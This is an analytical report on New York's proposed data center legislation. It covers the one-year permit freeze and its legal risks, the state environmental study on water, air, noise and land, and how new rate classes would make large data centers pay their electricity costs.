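The Business Council of New York State also sees significant uncertainty for projects that have state and local approval but have not started construction. The bill is fairly clear that a project already holding every DEC permit it needs could start construction during the year, because the freeze would not cancel existing permits or forbid building. A project that still needed a DEC permit could not get it during the freeze unless DEC accepted that construction had already begun.

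Few projects could use the construction exemption, since only one in NYISO's queue was under construction in May. The wording may still change. During the Senate debate, Gonzalez said she expected chapter amendments, according to Greenberg Traurig.

### Four test projects

These four invented projects show how the rules would work in practice.

| Project | Would the freeze apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
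| New 15 MW data center | No | Its peak demand is below 20 MW |
| New 30 MW data center | Yes | It is a large data center and construction has not begun |
| 60 MW data center already under construction | No | Construction began before the effective date |
| 100 MW expansion of a data center with DEC permits | Unclear | The bill does not explain how the exemptions apply to expansions |

The owner of the 15 MW project would need to check what else it runs on the site. If it already had a 10 MW data center there, the two would total 25 MW, and the freeze would probably apply.

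The developer of the 30 MW project could spend the year on zoning, the utility connection and the public hearing. The governor's order does not affect this project because its threshold is 50 MW, so only the bill would delay it.

The 60 MW project might still need a DEC permit, such as an air permit for its generators. DEC could issue the permit during the freeze, but the exemptions do not cover the hearing rule. As the bill is written, a half-finished data center might have to wait about four months while its owner gave notice, held a hearing and let the three months pass.

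The expansion is the hardest case. If DEC could approve it by modifying the site's existing permits, the freeze would not apply. If it needed a new permit to draw river water for the first time, its owner could argue that the exemption protects large data centers that began construction in time, and that this one began years ago. On that reading, every large data center already operating in New York could expand without being subject to the freeze. DEC could respond that 100 MW of new computing is a large data center by itself. The owner would have some support from the bill's wording, because the rules on host communities and construction wages explicitly mention expansions and the freeze does not. The owner's case would be weaker if the original site was below 20 MW, because it would not have been a large data center when construction began.

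### The argument for a pause

The state could adopt either the freeze or the bill's lasting rules without the other. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed the freeze but nothing else in the bill, according to *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (Dalban, 2026). Supporters of the freeze therefore have to show why the state should stop issuing permits while it writes the rules. Their argument depends on three premises: that projects are arriving faster than the state is writing rules, that approvals are hard to undo, and that a year is enough time to write the rules.

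NYISO's queue already held 48 large loads at the end of 2025, according to Best Law Firms, before the PSC opened its proceeding on them. This is the main evidence that projects are arriving faster than rules. Bridge Rauch of the Clean Air Coalition of Western New York told Dalban that hyperscale data centers were a new and unregulated industry and communities and the state needed time to pass rules for them. Gay Nicholson of Sustainable Finger Lakes, a nonprofit that opposes the Lansing project, said that volunteer planning board members should not have to do the analysis and stand up to developers' lawyers.

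Data centers already need approvals, so "unregulated" goes too far. But the premise is right about applications, and it holds even though developers will probably never build most of the projects in the queue. One 500 MW data center would use up the grid's whole margin for summer 2026. The state also has to approve a project long before it draws any power, so if it waited for construction to pick up, it would write the rules too late for the first projects.

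The premise that approvals are hard to undo is true of only some harms. Later rules won't move a data center that has already been built on farmland or beside a forest, or the power lines and substations built to serve it. *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Hirschfeld, 2026) reports that some commenters in the PSC's proceeding worried that data centers could become stranded assets. Other customers could then have to pay for the equipment.

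Many of the bill's rules, however, would also apply to data centers that are already running. Existing sites would have two years to meet new energy efficiency goals, and those of 5 MW or more would have to buy renewable power on the same schedule as new ones. Large existing sites would also move into the new rate class. The state could apply all of these rules without halting permits. It can also reduce the risk of stranded equipment by requiring deposits or minimum payments before a project connects. The premise is strongest for decisions about location, noise and water supply, but towns make many of those decisions and could keep making them during the freeze.

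The bill's own timetable is the best evidence that a year is not enough. Of the major sets of standards, only the energy efficiency goals are due within the year, and DEC's environmental study is due six months after the freeze ends. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030 to put the new rate classes fully into effect. The PSC would have 90 days to open a proceeding on payments to host communities, but no deadline for finishing it. The Business Council of New York State calls the freeze "delay for the sake of delay".

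A year may well be enough for rules on connecting to the grid, because the PSC has a head start, but it is probably too short for environmental rules based on DEC's study. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the PSC would have been working on its rules for large loads for about 22 months by the time the freeze ended. The hearing requirement would already be in force. The legislature could also have extended the freeze in its 2027 session, although that would take another vote and signature.

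The most important objection to the freeze is that, even if all three premises were true, regulators could write rules while DEC kept issuing permits. For example, according to Hirschfeld, the PSC has a proceeding to consider whether large users should supply their own power or storage, cut back when the grid is strained, sign long-term contracts or pay special charges. The Business Council expects the state to adopt new connection requirements through this proceeding, and says they could include financial guarantees and community benefit agreements. Cuddy & Feder also ask whether the state could achieve most of the bill's goals administratively, without a moratorium.

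Supporters can reply that a freeze prevents developers from rushing to get permits before stricter rules arrive. But the state could address much of this problem more narrowly by making each new permit or grid connection subject to later rules. Developers could then build at their own risk. This would work well for electricity charges, which can change after a data center opens. It would work less well for a site's location, and the PSC does not decide where data centers go.

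The February bill had no fixed end date, which gave developers a reason to want the agencies to finish their work quickly. Under the bill that passed, the freeze lasts one year, so developers who disliked the proposed rules could wait for permits to resume and would have little reason to help the agencies finish sooner.

The effect of the freeze would depend on how many approvals DEC would otherwise have issued that year. That number is probably small, because most projects in NYISO's queue had not completed its impact study as of May. If so, both the cost to developers and the harm prevented would be modest. The freeze would matter most for a few very large projects close to approval, such as the one at STAMP.

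### Whether a freeze is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it burdens an owner heavily enough. The leading case on temporary building freezes is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision. *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (Environmental Law Institute, 2002) explains that the agency had halted development around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it prepared a land-use plan. Landowners argued that a temporary ban on all development was automatically a taking. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which generally requires compensation when a regulation leaves land with no economic use.

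The court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned for the majority that paying owners for every delay would make routine government too expensive or encourage hasty decisions, according to the California Planning & Development Report. Courts must instead weigh all the circumstances. The law firm Farrell Fritz lists the main ones as the economic effect on the owner, how far the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. Governments nearly always win under this test, according to the California Planning & Development Report.

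Stevens wrote, in a passage reprinted in *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*, that it may be right to view any moratorium of more than a year with "special skepticism". But the trial court had found that the Tahoe agency's 32 months were not unreasonable, and the Supreme Court did not treat the length as decisive.

New York's freeze should be easier to defend than Tahoe's. It would last one year and stop only one kind of project. Owners could still use their land for other things, so the rule from *Lucas* would rarely apply. A developer without a permit also has a weak claim that it expected one by a particular date. Even in the Tahoe dissent, *Supreme Court Dissenting Opinion III*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist (2002) accepted that principles of state property law can keep a delay in a land-use decision from being a taking.

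A developer's strongest takings claim would probably involve a project of 50 MW or more that the governor's order has held up since July 2026. If Hochul signed the bill in mid-December, that project could wait about 17 months in all, long enough to raise Stevens's concern. The developer could also argue that the state did not need the year for planning, since DEC's study is due after it ends. Neither argument seems likely to win, because the court accepted a 32-month freeze at Lake Tahoe. Even a successful claim would normally bring compensation, and DEC could keep withholding permits.

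The notes on the bill by Greenberg Traurig, Hirschfeld, Cuddy & Feder, and Rudin and Shparber do not predict a constitutional challenge. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a working paper, counted at least 222 communities in 30 states that had adopted moratoriums on data centers, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage by April 2026, with litigation under way in several places. Opponents of a local moratorium often argue that the town exceeded the powers the state gave it, but that argument would not work against the state legislature. In New York, a lawsuit over the bill's wording seems more likely. A developer whom DEC turned away could file an Article 78 petition, arguing that construction had begun in time or that the project needed only a modification to an existing permit.

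## The state environmental study and the harms it would measure

Assemblymember Anna Kelles, who sponsored the original three-year moratorium, argues that the state cannot reduce the harm from large data centers until it knows how great it is, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*. The bill would have DEC study the whole industry. It would also require each developer to present its project at a local hearing before DEC could issue a permit. New York has few large data centers, so most of the evidence about their effects comes from other states.

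### What DEC would have to count

DEC would write an environmental impact report in consultation with the Department of Public Service, the Department of Health, NYISO and the Environmental Facilities Corporation, a state body that finances water and sewer projects. The report would cover every data center of at least 1 MW, along with current proposals and expected growth. The bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, lists what the report must include.

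| Subject | What the report must include |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Amount used, how it is generated, expected growth, discounts and subsidies |
| Water | Sources, daily use, evaporation, temperature of water taken and returned, effects on local water systems and bills |
| Land | Acreage, effects on prime farmland, reuse of vacant public sites |
| Air and climate | Greenhouse gases and other pollutants from each data center |
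| Noise | Levels at regular intervals from the property line to half a mile beyond it |
| Electronic waste | Volume, type, and methods of disposal and recycling |
| Nearby communities | Health and pollution effects on disadvantaged communities and recognized Indigenous nations within ten miles |
| Public money | State and local tax breaks and other aid |

DEC would also have to recommend laws and regulations to reduce these effects, but nobody would have to adopt them. The February moratorium bill (New York State Senate, 2026) went further and required DEC to issue regulations based on its study.

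The list also leaves out some of what the February bill covered, including grid reliability, transmission constraints and the effect on utility rates. In an August newsletter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), Kelles told constituents that the report would examine reliability and the need for new power plants and lines. The text doesn't require this, but DEC could add it because the list is not exhaustive.

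Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Scientific American that data and transparency would be the state's biggest difficulty. The magazine's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* reports that facility-level figures on water and energy are often unavailable or inconsistent. Some developers have had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements about their projects, Dalban reported in June. The bill makes DEC responsible for disclosing existing data centers' greenhouse gas emissions for the report, although Dalban wrote that the data centers would have to do so themselves. The bill gives DEC no new power to demand records from operators and no money to take measurements.

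DEC would have some information from its own permits. For example, large water users that draw directly from a lake, river or well already report their withdrawals to DEC. A data center that buys water from a town would not appear in those reports, so DEC would have to ask the town or the operator.

The Business Council of New York State objects that the report would ignore the economic benefits of data centers. It calls this inconsistent with the State Environmental Quality Review Act, under which agencies weigh environmental effects against social and economic ones. The legal objection is weak because that balancing applies when an agency makes a decision, and this report would not approve or reject anything. The policy objection is stronger, since DEC would be recommending laws after adding up the industry's tax breaks but not necessarily the taxes it pays. The council wants a broader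 review covering energy, the environment and the economy.

The council also calls the ten-mile radius arbitrary and notes that existing law already protects disadvantaged communities, which the state has identified as bearing heavy environmental and economic burdens. A circle that size covers 314 square miles, slightly more than the land area of New York City. That is far too wide for measuring noise, and an average could hide serious effects on the nearest streets. The radius makes more sense for studying a shared lake or air pollution that travels. DEC could avoid the problem by reporting effects at several distances.

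### A report due after the freeze ends

The final report would be due within 18 months of Governor Hochul's signature, six months after the freeze would end. If she signed on December 20, 2026, the freeze would end in December 2027 and the report would be due by June 2028. Under the Senate text, the Department of Environmental Conservation would first have to post a draft and take public comments for at least 120 days.

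| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Freeze begins | December 20, 2026 |
| Latest date for a draft if the final report is to appear before the freeze ends | August 22, 2027 |
| DEC can issue permits again | December 20, 2027 |
| Latest date for a draft if the final report is to be on time | February 21, 2028 |
| Final report due | June 20, 2028 |

DEC could therefore meet its deadline without publishing even a draft during the freeze. In practice, it would have to post the draft earlier than these dates suggest to leave time to read the comments and revise.

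The gap probably comes from the compromise over the length of the freeze. The February bill set 18 months as the earliest date for the final study. The June bill made 18 months the deadline, which sped up the study, but it shortened the freeze by much more.

Kelles's newsletter describes the pause as lasting while the state studies the industry and develops rules, and does not mention the later deadline. In a July 13 letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026), more than 100 groups urged Hochul to sign the bill and praised both the pause and the report, but they did not address the gap either. The Business Council cited the gap as a reason to doubt that the pause had a purpose.

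The gap weakens Kelles's argument for the freeze, because the bill would let DEC approve a data center before learning how large the harm is. DEC could still apply some of the findings to projects it has already approved. For instance, water discharge permits last up to five years, and DEC can tighten their conditions when it renews them.

A chapter amendment could shorten the deadline or extend the freeze until the report is final. DEC might struggle to measure every data center in the state in less than a year, and an open-ended freeze would undo the compromise that got the bill through the Assembly. The generic environmental impact statement that Hochul's executive order requires may supply some of the data sooner.

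DEC would have to hold hearings in at least five of the state's nine regions, down from all nine in the February bill. The long comment period matters to the bill's supporters. In October, Kelles, Senator Liz Krueger and 54 other legislators also asked for 120 days of comment and five hearings on the scope of the executive order's review, according to the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026).

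### The hearing before each permit

The bill's hearing rule, which requires 30 days' notice and a three-month wait before any DEC approval, would stay in effect after the freeze ends. The developer of a large data center would have to hold the hearing in person in at least one city, town or village where the project would be built, and pay all the costs, including those of DEC and the Department of Public Service.

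The notice would have to give the site's exact location and explain in detail:

- the project's expected energy use and its effects on the energy system
- its expected water use and wastewater
- the state and local incentives it has received or applied for

The notice would help in towns where residents have had trouble learning basic facts. In Genesee County, for example, residents would have found the size of Stream's subsidy request and the water figures in the same document. The notice would not have to include estimates of noise or air pollution, or the number of diesel generators at the site. At the hearing, the developer would have to address its efforts to reduce harm to the community and its environment, but the bill does not specify how much evidence the developer must bring.

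The rule also leaves out some of the people most affected. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation is not a city, town or village, so Stream would not have to send it notice of the STAMP project or hold a hearing there. A developer building at the edge of a town would not have to notify residents across the town line. DEC and the PSC can set further hearing requirements and could use that power to include neighbors.

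DEC would not have to respond to comments or reject a project that most speakers opposed, but the three-month wait would give it time to investigate their concerns before deciding. If the developer held the hearing during the freeze, residents would probably have to comment without seeing the state's findings on other data centers.

### Water use depends on the cooling system

Most of a data center's direct water use is for cooling. In an evaporative system, water absorbs heat from the computers, and some of the water evaporates in a cooling tower. Evaporating a gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site cooled entirely this way would lose about 9,400 gallons a day for each megawatt it used. A 20 MW data center would lose close to 190,000 gallons a day. It would take in more than that, because operators regularly flush the towers to remove minerals.

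| Cooling system | How the heat leaves | Evaporation at a 50 MW site | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative towers | Water evaporates into the air | Up to 470,000 gallons a day | High water consumption |
| Closed loop with dry coolers | Fans blow air over sealed pipes | Almost none | Higher electricity use, and noise from the fans |
| Lake or river water used once | Warm water returns to the source | Little on site | Warmer water near the outlet |

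These are upper limits for evaporation. The water figures depend on the weather as well as the equipment, and many sites cool with outside air for much of the year.

Developers often answer concerns about water by promising a closed loop. This can nearly eliminate evaporation, but only if the loop releases its heat through dry coolers. Some closed loops pass their heat to an evaporative tower instead. Closed-loop cooling can also use much more energy, Eric Sjöstedt, a researcher at Virginia Tech, told Scientific American. In southern Nevada, where water is scarce, the water authority backed a moratorium on evaporative cooling in new commercial and industrial buildings. Dry cooling is easier in New York's cooler climate, but the state also has more water, so saving it is less urgent in many places.

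National estimates suggest that the typical data center evaporates far less water than the maximum. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, modeled the country's servers and cooling systems for its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The lab estimated that data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, roughly a quarter of what they would have lost if evaporation had removed all their heat. Power plants consumed about 12 times as much water generating electricity for the data centers.

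The February bill's findings greatly overstate direct water use. They say that tripling the number of data centers would require as much water as 18.5 million households use, "just for cooling the servers". Tripling the laboratory's figure gives about 52 billion gallons a year, enough for fewer than 500,000 households using 300 gallons a day each. Even with a much lower estimate of household use, the claim is more than ten times too high. The New York State Senate's June press release for Gonzalez was better supported, since it said only that data centers use billions of gallons a year.

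Virginia's legislative audit commission examined water records for *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) and found that most data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. In Newton County, Georgia, a Meta data center uses about 500,000 gallons of water a day, a tenth of the county's total, the New York Times reported in 2025. Nearby homeowners blamed its construction for problems with their well, but a groundwater study commissioned by Meta found no such effect. A state average is a poor guide to how one large site will affect a small water system.

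New York's own evidence consists mostly of projections. The Auburn speaker probably exaggerated in warning that Lysander's proposed data center could use several times as much water as the city. At 300 MW, a fully evaporative cooling system would lose 2.8 million gallons a day, about what 28,000 people use at 100 gallons each. Auburn has close to that many people, so the site might use about as much water as the city. With dry coolers, it would use very little.

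For the Finger Lakes, water temperature may matter more than water quantity. *Seneca Lake Pure Waters urges stronger scrutiny of data centers' effects* (2026) reports that the Seneca Lake Pure Waters Association asked state regulators in October to study how data centers could affect water supplies, lake temperatures and aquatic life. Warm water holds less oxygen and can encourage algae. The bill's report would have to record the temperature of the water data centers withdraw and return, and the local effects of the discharge.

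In May, Senator Leroy Comrie had proposed much stricter rules in the *Data Center Water Stewardship and Reuse Act* (2026), New York State Senate bill S10487, which is probably the Comrie bill that the June press release lists as S10847. New data centers of 10 MW or more would have had to get at least 60 percent of their cooling water from recycled or other nonpotable sources, and existing ones would have had to halve their use of drinking water by 2031. Operators would have had to file annual water reports, with fines of up to $50,000 a day for violations. The June bill keeps Comrie's definition of closed-loop cooling and lists such systems among the measures a data center might fund to protect local water, but it drops the numerical limits and annual reports.

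### Air pollution from generators and power plants

A data center's air pollution comes from its backup generators and from the power plants that supply it. Diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and fine particles that can damage the heart and lungs. A 500 MW site would need about 200 generators of 2.5 MW to back up its full load. Operators test them regularly but otherwise run them mainly during power outages.

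The industry usually answers that backup generators seldom run and already need permits. Virginia's audit commission largely agreed, finding that operators made little use of them and that existing regulations mostly limited the harm. This is useful evidence because northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else. It may be less reassuring for New York if data centers start cutting their demand on hot days to help the grid, as the PSC is considering. An operator that switched to diesel to do this would add pollution on the days when smog is often worst. DEC could prevent this through permit conditions.

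Gas turbines are a bigger concern because they can run all day. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data center with turbines while it waited for more grid power. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial images in 2025. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analyzed satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79 percent higher than before it opened, Time reported. A peak is a short-term maximum, and satellites measure pollution through a column of air rather than at the height where people breathe. Air tests for the city in June 2025 found no pollutant at a dangerous level but did not include ozone, the main component of smog. Both results can be true, and neither establishes how residents' long-term exposure changed.

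Developers of most large loads in New York's queue have said they do not plan to generate their own power, so Memphis shows what could happen in New York rather than what is expected to happen. New York has one comparable case. Greenidge Generation revived a fossil fuel power plant on Seneca Lake to mine bitcoin and now presents itself as an AI data center developer, according to Yvonne Taylor of Seneca Lake Guardian in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). More developers might generate their own power if the grid could not connect them quickly. You told Scientific American that asking data centers to bring their own power could worsen air pollution unless the state also regulated the source.

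For data centers that use the grid, the effect on emissions depends on which power plants increase their output to supply them. According to national figures cited in the February bill, fossil fuels generate 56 percent of data centers' electricity, and that electricity is 48 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average. Those figures would be a poor guide to upstate New York, which gets most of its power from hydroelectric dams and nuclear plants. But a new data center can raise emissions there by using clean power that would otherwise have replaced power from gas. A useful state study would estimate this change as well as record how the state generates its electricity now.

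Buffalo Niagara Waterkeeper's *data center moratorium 2026* (2026) claims that about 24 data centers in western New York are already harming residents through noise and air pollution. DEC's report could test this claim because it would have to give pollution and noise figures for each site.

### Noise beyond half a mile

Cooling fans make noise day and night, and generators add louder noise during tests and power outages. Krueger described this as "headache-inducing noise pollution for miles around" in the Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium Bill*. Both Krueger's February bill and the June bill would have DEC measure noise only within half a mile of the property line.

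A simple calculation suggests that half a mile may be too short. Over open ground, sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a data center produced 60 decibels, about the level of conversation, at 400 feet, it would produce about 44 at half a mile and 32 at two miles. A quiet rural night can be close to 30 decibels, so people could clearly hear the site at half a mile and might faintly hear it at two. Hills, trees and wind change these figures a great deal, and low-pitched hums carry farther than high-pitched ones.

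Loudness is also an incomplete measure of the harm. Virginia's audit commission found that data center noise was generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but that constant noise had become a problem for some nearby residents. A New York study that reported only an average decibel level could miss the low hum that residents complain about. DEC could address this by measuring low frequencies separately and taking readings at night.

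Developers can reduce noise with quieter fans, sound walls and more distance from homes. In the calculation above, the 400-foot buffer planned around Stream's site would still leave noise as loud as conversation. A quieter site would need a smaller buffer, so a town needs the equipment's noise ratings before it can judge whether a buffer is wide enough. The statewide study would give towns measurements from working data centers to compare with a developer's predictions.

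### Farmland and electronic waste

The clearest New York example of a threat to farmland is Eco-Yotta's proposed site in Oneonta, which town supervisor William Rivera described to Dalban as pristine farmland. If each of the 51 large loads in NYISO's May queue took 150 acres of farmland, roughly the size of the Oneonta site, the total would be 7,650 acres, or about 0.1 percent of the state's 6.5 million acres of farms. Data centers are therefore unlikely to noticeably reduce New York's food production. The loss could still matter to a town, especially if a site took its best soil or split up land that a farmer needed to keep together.

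Developers can avoid farmland by building on old industrial sites, as TeraWulf plans to do in Lansing and Riverview plans to do in Tonawanda. The report would have to examine whether data centers are reusing vacant public land, and how much of it is available. Reuse can still leave problems, since an old power plant with a strong grid connection may sit beside a lake or near homes.

The evidence on electronic waste is the thinnest. The February bill states that AI hardware lasts two to five years, and that the AI boom could generate up to 5 million tons of waste annually by 2030. The second figure appears to confuse an annual amount with a total. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) estimates that generative AI would produce between 1.2 and 5 million metric tons worldwide in total from 2020 to 2030, depending on how fast it grows. It also finds that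 longer use, repair and recycling could cut the waste by 16 to 86 percent.

The Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026), which the Data Center Coalition also signed, concedes that data center growth "poses energy and environmental challenges" but calls a moratorium unnecessary. Evidence from other states suggests that the harms vary so much with location and equipment that permit reviews can address many of them site by site. The statewide study would be most valuable for effects that a single review can miss, such as several data centers drawing water from the same lake or running their generators on the same hot afternoon.

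## Who pays for the electricity data centers need

Residents who opposed data centers in Lansing, Tonawanda and Genesee County all worried about their electricity bills. A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and what rates the data center pays. The legislation would make large data centers pay every cost of serving them, including any increase they cause in the price of power. Calculating that increase is much harder than charging a data center for its own substation, which is fairly easy.

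### How a data center changes other people's bills

A New York electricity bill has two main parts. Delivery charges pay for the local utility's wires, substations and staff. Supply charges pay for the power itself, which comes mostly from the wholesale market that NYISO runs.

A data center of several hundred megawatts usually needs a new substation and stronger lines. The New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), which opened its case on large loads, describes the existing rule as "beneficiary pays", meaning that a new customer pays for upgrades that directly benefit it. The utility recovers the cost of shared equipment from all its customers, usually over decades and with a return for its investors. Most disputes are about which equipment counts as shared. For example, a stronger line 50 miles away might be needed only because of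 the data center but also make service more reliable for thousands of homes.

A data center also affects the price of power. NYISO accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough to meet demand, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Extra demand brings in a more expensive plant, so every buyer pays more. Customers also pay for capacity, which is a power plant's commitment to be available when demand peaks. Capacity prices rise steeply when the grid has little spare capacity.

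If a data center closes early, or never opens after the utility has built equipment for it, the utility's other customers usually keep paying for that equipment. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) gives two reasons a data center could close early or never open: AI companies might never turn a profit, or better hardware and software might reduce the power they need. In New York, customers mainly risk paying for unused wires, because private companies own most of the power plants and take the loss if they build one that nobody needs.

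A data center can also lower other customers' bills. Most of a grid's costs stay the same however much power it carries. A data center runs day and night, so it buys a lot of electricity and can pay a large share of these fixed costs.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh), so delivery costs $100 per MWh. Power costs another $60 per MWh. For simplicity, every customer pays the same rates, so a household that uses 6 MWh a year pays $960. Then a data center opens and uses 2 million MWh a year, a constant draw of about 230 MW.

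| | Before | Data center on a grid with spare capacity | Data center on a tight grid | Tight grid after the data center closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of upgrades | None | $20 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Electricity sold (million MWh) | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Delivery per MWh | $100 | $85 | $100 | $120 |
| Power per MWh | $60 | $62 | $75 | $60 |
| Household's yearly bill | $960 | $882 | $1,050 | $1,080 |

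The household saves $78 a year if the grid has spare capacity. If the grid is tight, the household pays $90 more. The whole increase comes from the higher price of power, because the data center's delivery payments happen to equal the cost of the upgrades. If the data center then closes, the price of power falls back, but the household pays $120 more than it did at the start.

In practice, large customers pay less per MWh for delivery than households do, because they connect at high voltage and don't use neighborhood lines. If this data center paid $50 per MWh for delivery instead of an equal share, the household would save only $36 on the grid with spare capacity and pay $150 more on the tight one.

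### What the bill would charge large data centers

Sections 3 to 5 of the bill deal with rates. The PSC would have to make each electric and gas utility, including municipal ones, create a separate service classification for data centers of 20 MW or more. A service classification is a group of customers charged under the same rates and terms. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the utility would have to assign this class all of the following:

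- the costs of serving large data centers, including upgrades, administration and operations
- the return that investors earn on that spending
- what state agencies and affected municipalities spend on carrying out these rate rules
- what state agencies spend on the bill's program of payments to host communities

The new rates would also have to limit the risks to other customers, in part by preventing increases in their surcharges and fixed monthly charges.

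The bill would go further than most rate classes do by requiring the PSC, working with NYISO, to make large data centers pay all the costs of any increase in commodity prices attributable to them. The PSC would do this through an adjustment updated every year. Commodity prices here include transmission fees as well as the price of the power or gas itself. Only increases after the bill takes effect would count.

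On the tight grid in the example, the data center would pay $200 million a year for the upgrades, $150 million for its own power, and $150 million to cover the extra $15 per MWh that everyone else was paying. In total, it would pay $500 million, or $250 per MWh, compared with $175 without the bill. The household's bill would stay at $960. The adjustment could therefore cost a data center as much as its power does, so a small change in how the PSC calculates it could matter a great deal to a developer.

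The bill does not settle whether the class should also help pay for wires that already exist. If it paid only the costs it added, other customers would be no worse off, but they would not get the savings a new customer can bring. The PSC could probably require a contribution, because it must approve the rates as just and reasonable.

The bill is weakest on what happens when a project fails. It assigns costs to the class as a whole, so if one data center closed, the others would pay for its unused equipment. A utility with only one large data center would have nobody left in the class to charge. Financial guarantees, such as a letter of credit or a surety bond, would solve this, but the bill allows the state to require them without obliging it to.

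Utilities elsewhere are relying more on such protections. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) describes research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that found special rates for large loads have spread quickly since early 2025. An upfront payment covers equipment before the utility builds it, an exit fee recovers what a departing customer still owes, and a ramp schedule commits the customer to a timetable for increasing its demand. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission concluded that the newest of these tariffs are the most powerful legal tool now available for protecting customers from failed projects. New York's PSC could include similar terms in the new class, and the instruction to limit risks to other customers would give it a good reason to do so. A chapter amendment changing "may" to "shall" would ensure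 that the PSC included them.

To enforce these requirements, the bill would bar the PSC from approving any rate change a utility requests unless the proposal includes the new class and the adjustment. New York utilities typically ask for new rates every few years, so most would have a reason to comply well before June 1, 2030, when the rules must be fully in effect. The restriction has no exception for rate cuts or for small utilities that no data center has approached. A utility with a rate request pending on the day Governor Hochul signed the bill would probably have to revise it.

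The same rules apply to gas, which matters if data centers generate their own power, as Hochul has urged them to do. A data center that burned gas on site would need less power from the grid but might need a new pipeline, and the gas utility would have to charge the cost of that pipeline to its own large data center class. Section 4 sets nearly identical rules for water companies and municipal water systems. A town that expanded its treatment plant for a data center would have to recover the cost from the data center.

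The electricity rules may miss much of the demand in the queue. They cover "electric corporations" and municipalities but do not mention the Long Island Power Authority or the New York Power Authority, which would connect close to half of that demand. The bill's section on host communities names the Long Island authority, so the drafters may have left both out of the rate rules on purpose. Some of the New York Power Authority's projects might buy delivery service from a regulated utility, but any that did not could fall outside the new class.

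### Tracing a price increase to one group of customers

In some towns it is easy to see what a large customer costs, because the town can tell how much extra power it is buying and who is using it. Several dozen upstate towns and villages run their own electric utilities and receive a fixed amount of cheap hydroelectric power from the New York Power Authority. When a town uses up its allocation, it buys more expensive power and spreads the cost over all its customers. According to the New York Public Service Commission, cryptocurrency miners threatened to use up these allocations, and in 2018 the commission let the municipal utilities charge them separate rates.

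A statewide market has no such record. To calculate the bill's adjustment, the PSC and NYISO would have to estimate what prices would have been without large data centers in New York, which nobody can observe. They would then multiply the difference between actual and estimated prices by the amount of power other customers bought.

The best-known attempt at this kind of estimate comes from PJM Interconnection, the neighboring grid, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions for capacity, normally three years ahead. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. The three auctions since then have had temporary price caps, with prices of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00. A home that draws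 3 kilowatts when demand on the grid peaks would account for about $32 a year in capacity costs at the lowest of these prices and $356 at the latest.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), recalculated the capacity auctions without data centers. It found that existing and forecast data centers added $6.5 billion to the cost of capacity for the year starting in June 2027, or 40 percent of the $16.4 billion total. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, said data centers added $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of the total, in the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over four auctions, according to Utility Dive.

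The latest $6.3 billion comes to about $94 for each person PJM serves, but households would share that cost with businesses. PJM (2026) also notes that the auction total overstates what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

According to Utility Dive, customers were paying about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for the forecast demand of data centers that developers had not yet built. This is less likely to happen in New York, because NYISO buys capacity for the coming season or month, by which time it is much clearer which data centers will be running. New York's capacity prices could still jump, but probably closer to when new data centers open.

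The monitor's estimate may be too high because it removes the data centers but keeps the same power plants. With lower prices, some old plants would probably have closed, which would have pushed prices back up. The price caps, however, lower the estimate, because they kept prices from reflecting the full effect of data centers. Monitoring Analytics calculates that without the caps, the auction for the year starting in June 2026 would have cost $19.3 billion instead of $16.1 billion.

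Estimates like these also depend on the market rules the analyst assumes. In 2024 the monitor argued that an auction should have produced lower prices. PJM (2024) replied that the monitor's earlier recommendations would have raised that auction's cost from $14.7 billion to $20.8 billion. They disagreed about auction rules, but PJM does not deny that data centers are raising prices. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes a shortage of 6,517 MW to a surge in data center demand combined with supply chain problems.

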